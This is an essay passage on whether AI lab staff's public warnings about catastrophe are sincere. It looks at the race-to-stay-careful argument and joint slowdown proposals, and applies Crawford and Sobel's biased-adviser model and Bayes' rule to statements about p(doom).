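The argument is sound if the second number is higher than the first, but nobody knows whether it is. A safety-minded company may set a good example and do useful research, but it also attracts money to the field and gives its rivals another competitor to beat. The difference between the two probabilities is probably much smaller than the uncertainty about either. Someone whose estimate varies from day to day as much as Paul Christiano's would struggle to detect a two-point effect, or even to tell its direction.

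Every company can also make the same argument about the others. If each believes it is the most careful, nearly all of them are wrong, and together they create the race that each gives as its reason for continuing. The conclusion is very convenient for the people who work there, because it justifies keeping a job that may make them rich. They may still believe it sincerely, since people are good at believing things that suit them.

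Even where the argument works, it justifies staying in the race but not moving as fast as possible, since a company could stay close enough to the frontier to influence others without trying to be first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, on the grounds that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. Hubinger named recursive self-improvement as his main worry.

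The objection is weaker against an individual employee. Anthropic could replace one safety researcher within months, and the replacement might be less worried. Resigning would then change little about the technology, unless the researcher could attract as much attention as Coxon did.

Proposals for a joint slowdown test the argument more directly, because companies couldn't say that their rivals would build the technology anyway if those rivals stopped too. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic suggested in June that a slowdown might benefit the world if other developers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Sincere people caught in a race would say these things, but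 such statements are also easy to make while an agreement looks unlikely. If governments offered an enforceable agreement, the companies' response would be far better evidence of their sincerity.

### A model of biased advice

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much a listener can learn from an adviser with different interests. It helps explain why a speaker who is not entirely trustworthy may still convey some information, and why exact numbers are the hardest to believe.

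Suppose a speaker believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is *s*, and the listener starts out thinking that every value of *s* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After hearing the speaker, the listener chooses a level of precaution, also between 0 and 1. The listener wants that level to equal *s*, while the speaker wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each one's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level they wanted. The speaker's statement doesn't itself affect either one's loss, and the listener can't check whether it is true.

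An exact number isn't credible in this situation. Suppose a speaker thinks the probability is 0.2 but wants precautions suited to a probability of 0.3. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would say 0.3. A listener who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the speaker would say 0.4, and the exaggeration would continue until the numbers meant nothing.

Two vaguer messages can survive, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". A listener who believes them does best by choosing the middle of each range:

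- After "below 0.3", the listener chooses 0.15.
- After "above 0.3", the listener chooses 0.65.

Listeners infer 0.15 from "below" and 0.65 from "above". A speaker with a credence of exactly 0.3 wants listeners to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits the speaker equally. A speaker at 0.2 wants them to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "below". A speaker at 0.5 wants them to believe 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, and so truthfully says "above". No speaker gains by lying, even though speakers are biased.

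The dividing line depends on the size of the bias, *b*. The speaker at the line *c* must be equally happy with either choice, so the speaker's ideal has to lie halfway between them:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = 0.5 − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, it falls to zero, so no "below" message is credible. At that bias or higher, the listener learns nothing and should ignore the speaker.

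A third message doesn't work at a bias of 0.1. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the other two would need widths of about 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. The listener can therefore learn from at most two messages, and both sides could also end up with the listener ignoring everything.

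The model works in reverse for an executive who wants people to worry less. If the executive prefers precautions 0.1 lower than the listener does, the line moves to 0.7, and the credible messages become "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". Because the listener knows the executive has a reason to reassure, a reassuring statement conveys only "below 0.7", which is not very comforting.

The thresholds don't carry over to p(doom). They depend on every credence being equally likely at first, whereas most people would expect a lab leader's to be well below 50%. Crawford and Sobel's listener also knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias, but nobody knows whether Amodei would prefer the public to be more worried, so that governments act, or less worried, so that customers stay. He speaks to governments, customers and his own staff at the same time.

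The model has no penalty for lying, but a false statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit, and most people dislike lying. Speakers also return to the subject year after year and have reputations to protect. These differences should make real statements more informative than the model implies. But the speaker in the basic model knows what the listener wants to know, whereas Hubinger knows his own credence but not the actual danger.

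The idea that vagueness can be a sign of honesty does carry over. Listeners who would distrust an exact figure from a speaker might still believe a rough one, so "non-zero" isn't always an evasion.

### How far a statement should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule can help weigh this evidence. Suppose that half of the lab researchers who think AI could kill everyone would say so in public, and that a fifth of those who don't think so would say it anyway, to promote the company or to fit in. Believers would then be 2.5 times as likely as non-believers to make the statement (0.5 ÷ 0.2), which is called the likelihood ratio. Both fractions are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

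A listener who starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, multiplies by 2.5 and gets odds of 2.5 to 1 that the researcher is sincere:

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 1) ≈ 71%

A more suspicious listener, who at first thinks there is only a 20% chance that the speaker is sincere, goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 0.625 to 1, or about 38%. The same statement can therefore reasonably leave one listener fairly convinced and another still doubtful.

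| Assumed evidence | Times as likely from a believer | Result from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Believers and non-believers equally likely to say it | 1 | 50% |
| A public warning | 2.5 | 71% |
| Two independent warnings of that kind, from one person | 6.25 | 86% |
| A costly act, such as giving up most of one's wealth | 10 | 91% |

In these terms, people who call the warnings marketing are claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the company's employees would say such things whatever they believed. Sacrifices are more informative because they deter non-believers more than believers. If 10% of believers would give up most of their wealth and only 1% of non-believers would, the act is rare in both groups but ten times as common among believers.

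The third row needs independent statements, which are hard to find. If Amodei repeats a figure that journalists already associate with him, the repetition adds little evidence beyond the first statement. A private email written years earlier to someone who didn't need persuading would add much more.

These percentages measure a listener's confidence that a speaker is sincere, not the probability of catastrophe. A listener could become 91% sure that Kokotajlo means what he says about AI and still think his 70% estimate of catastrophe is far too high.
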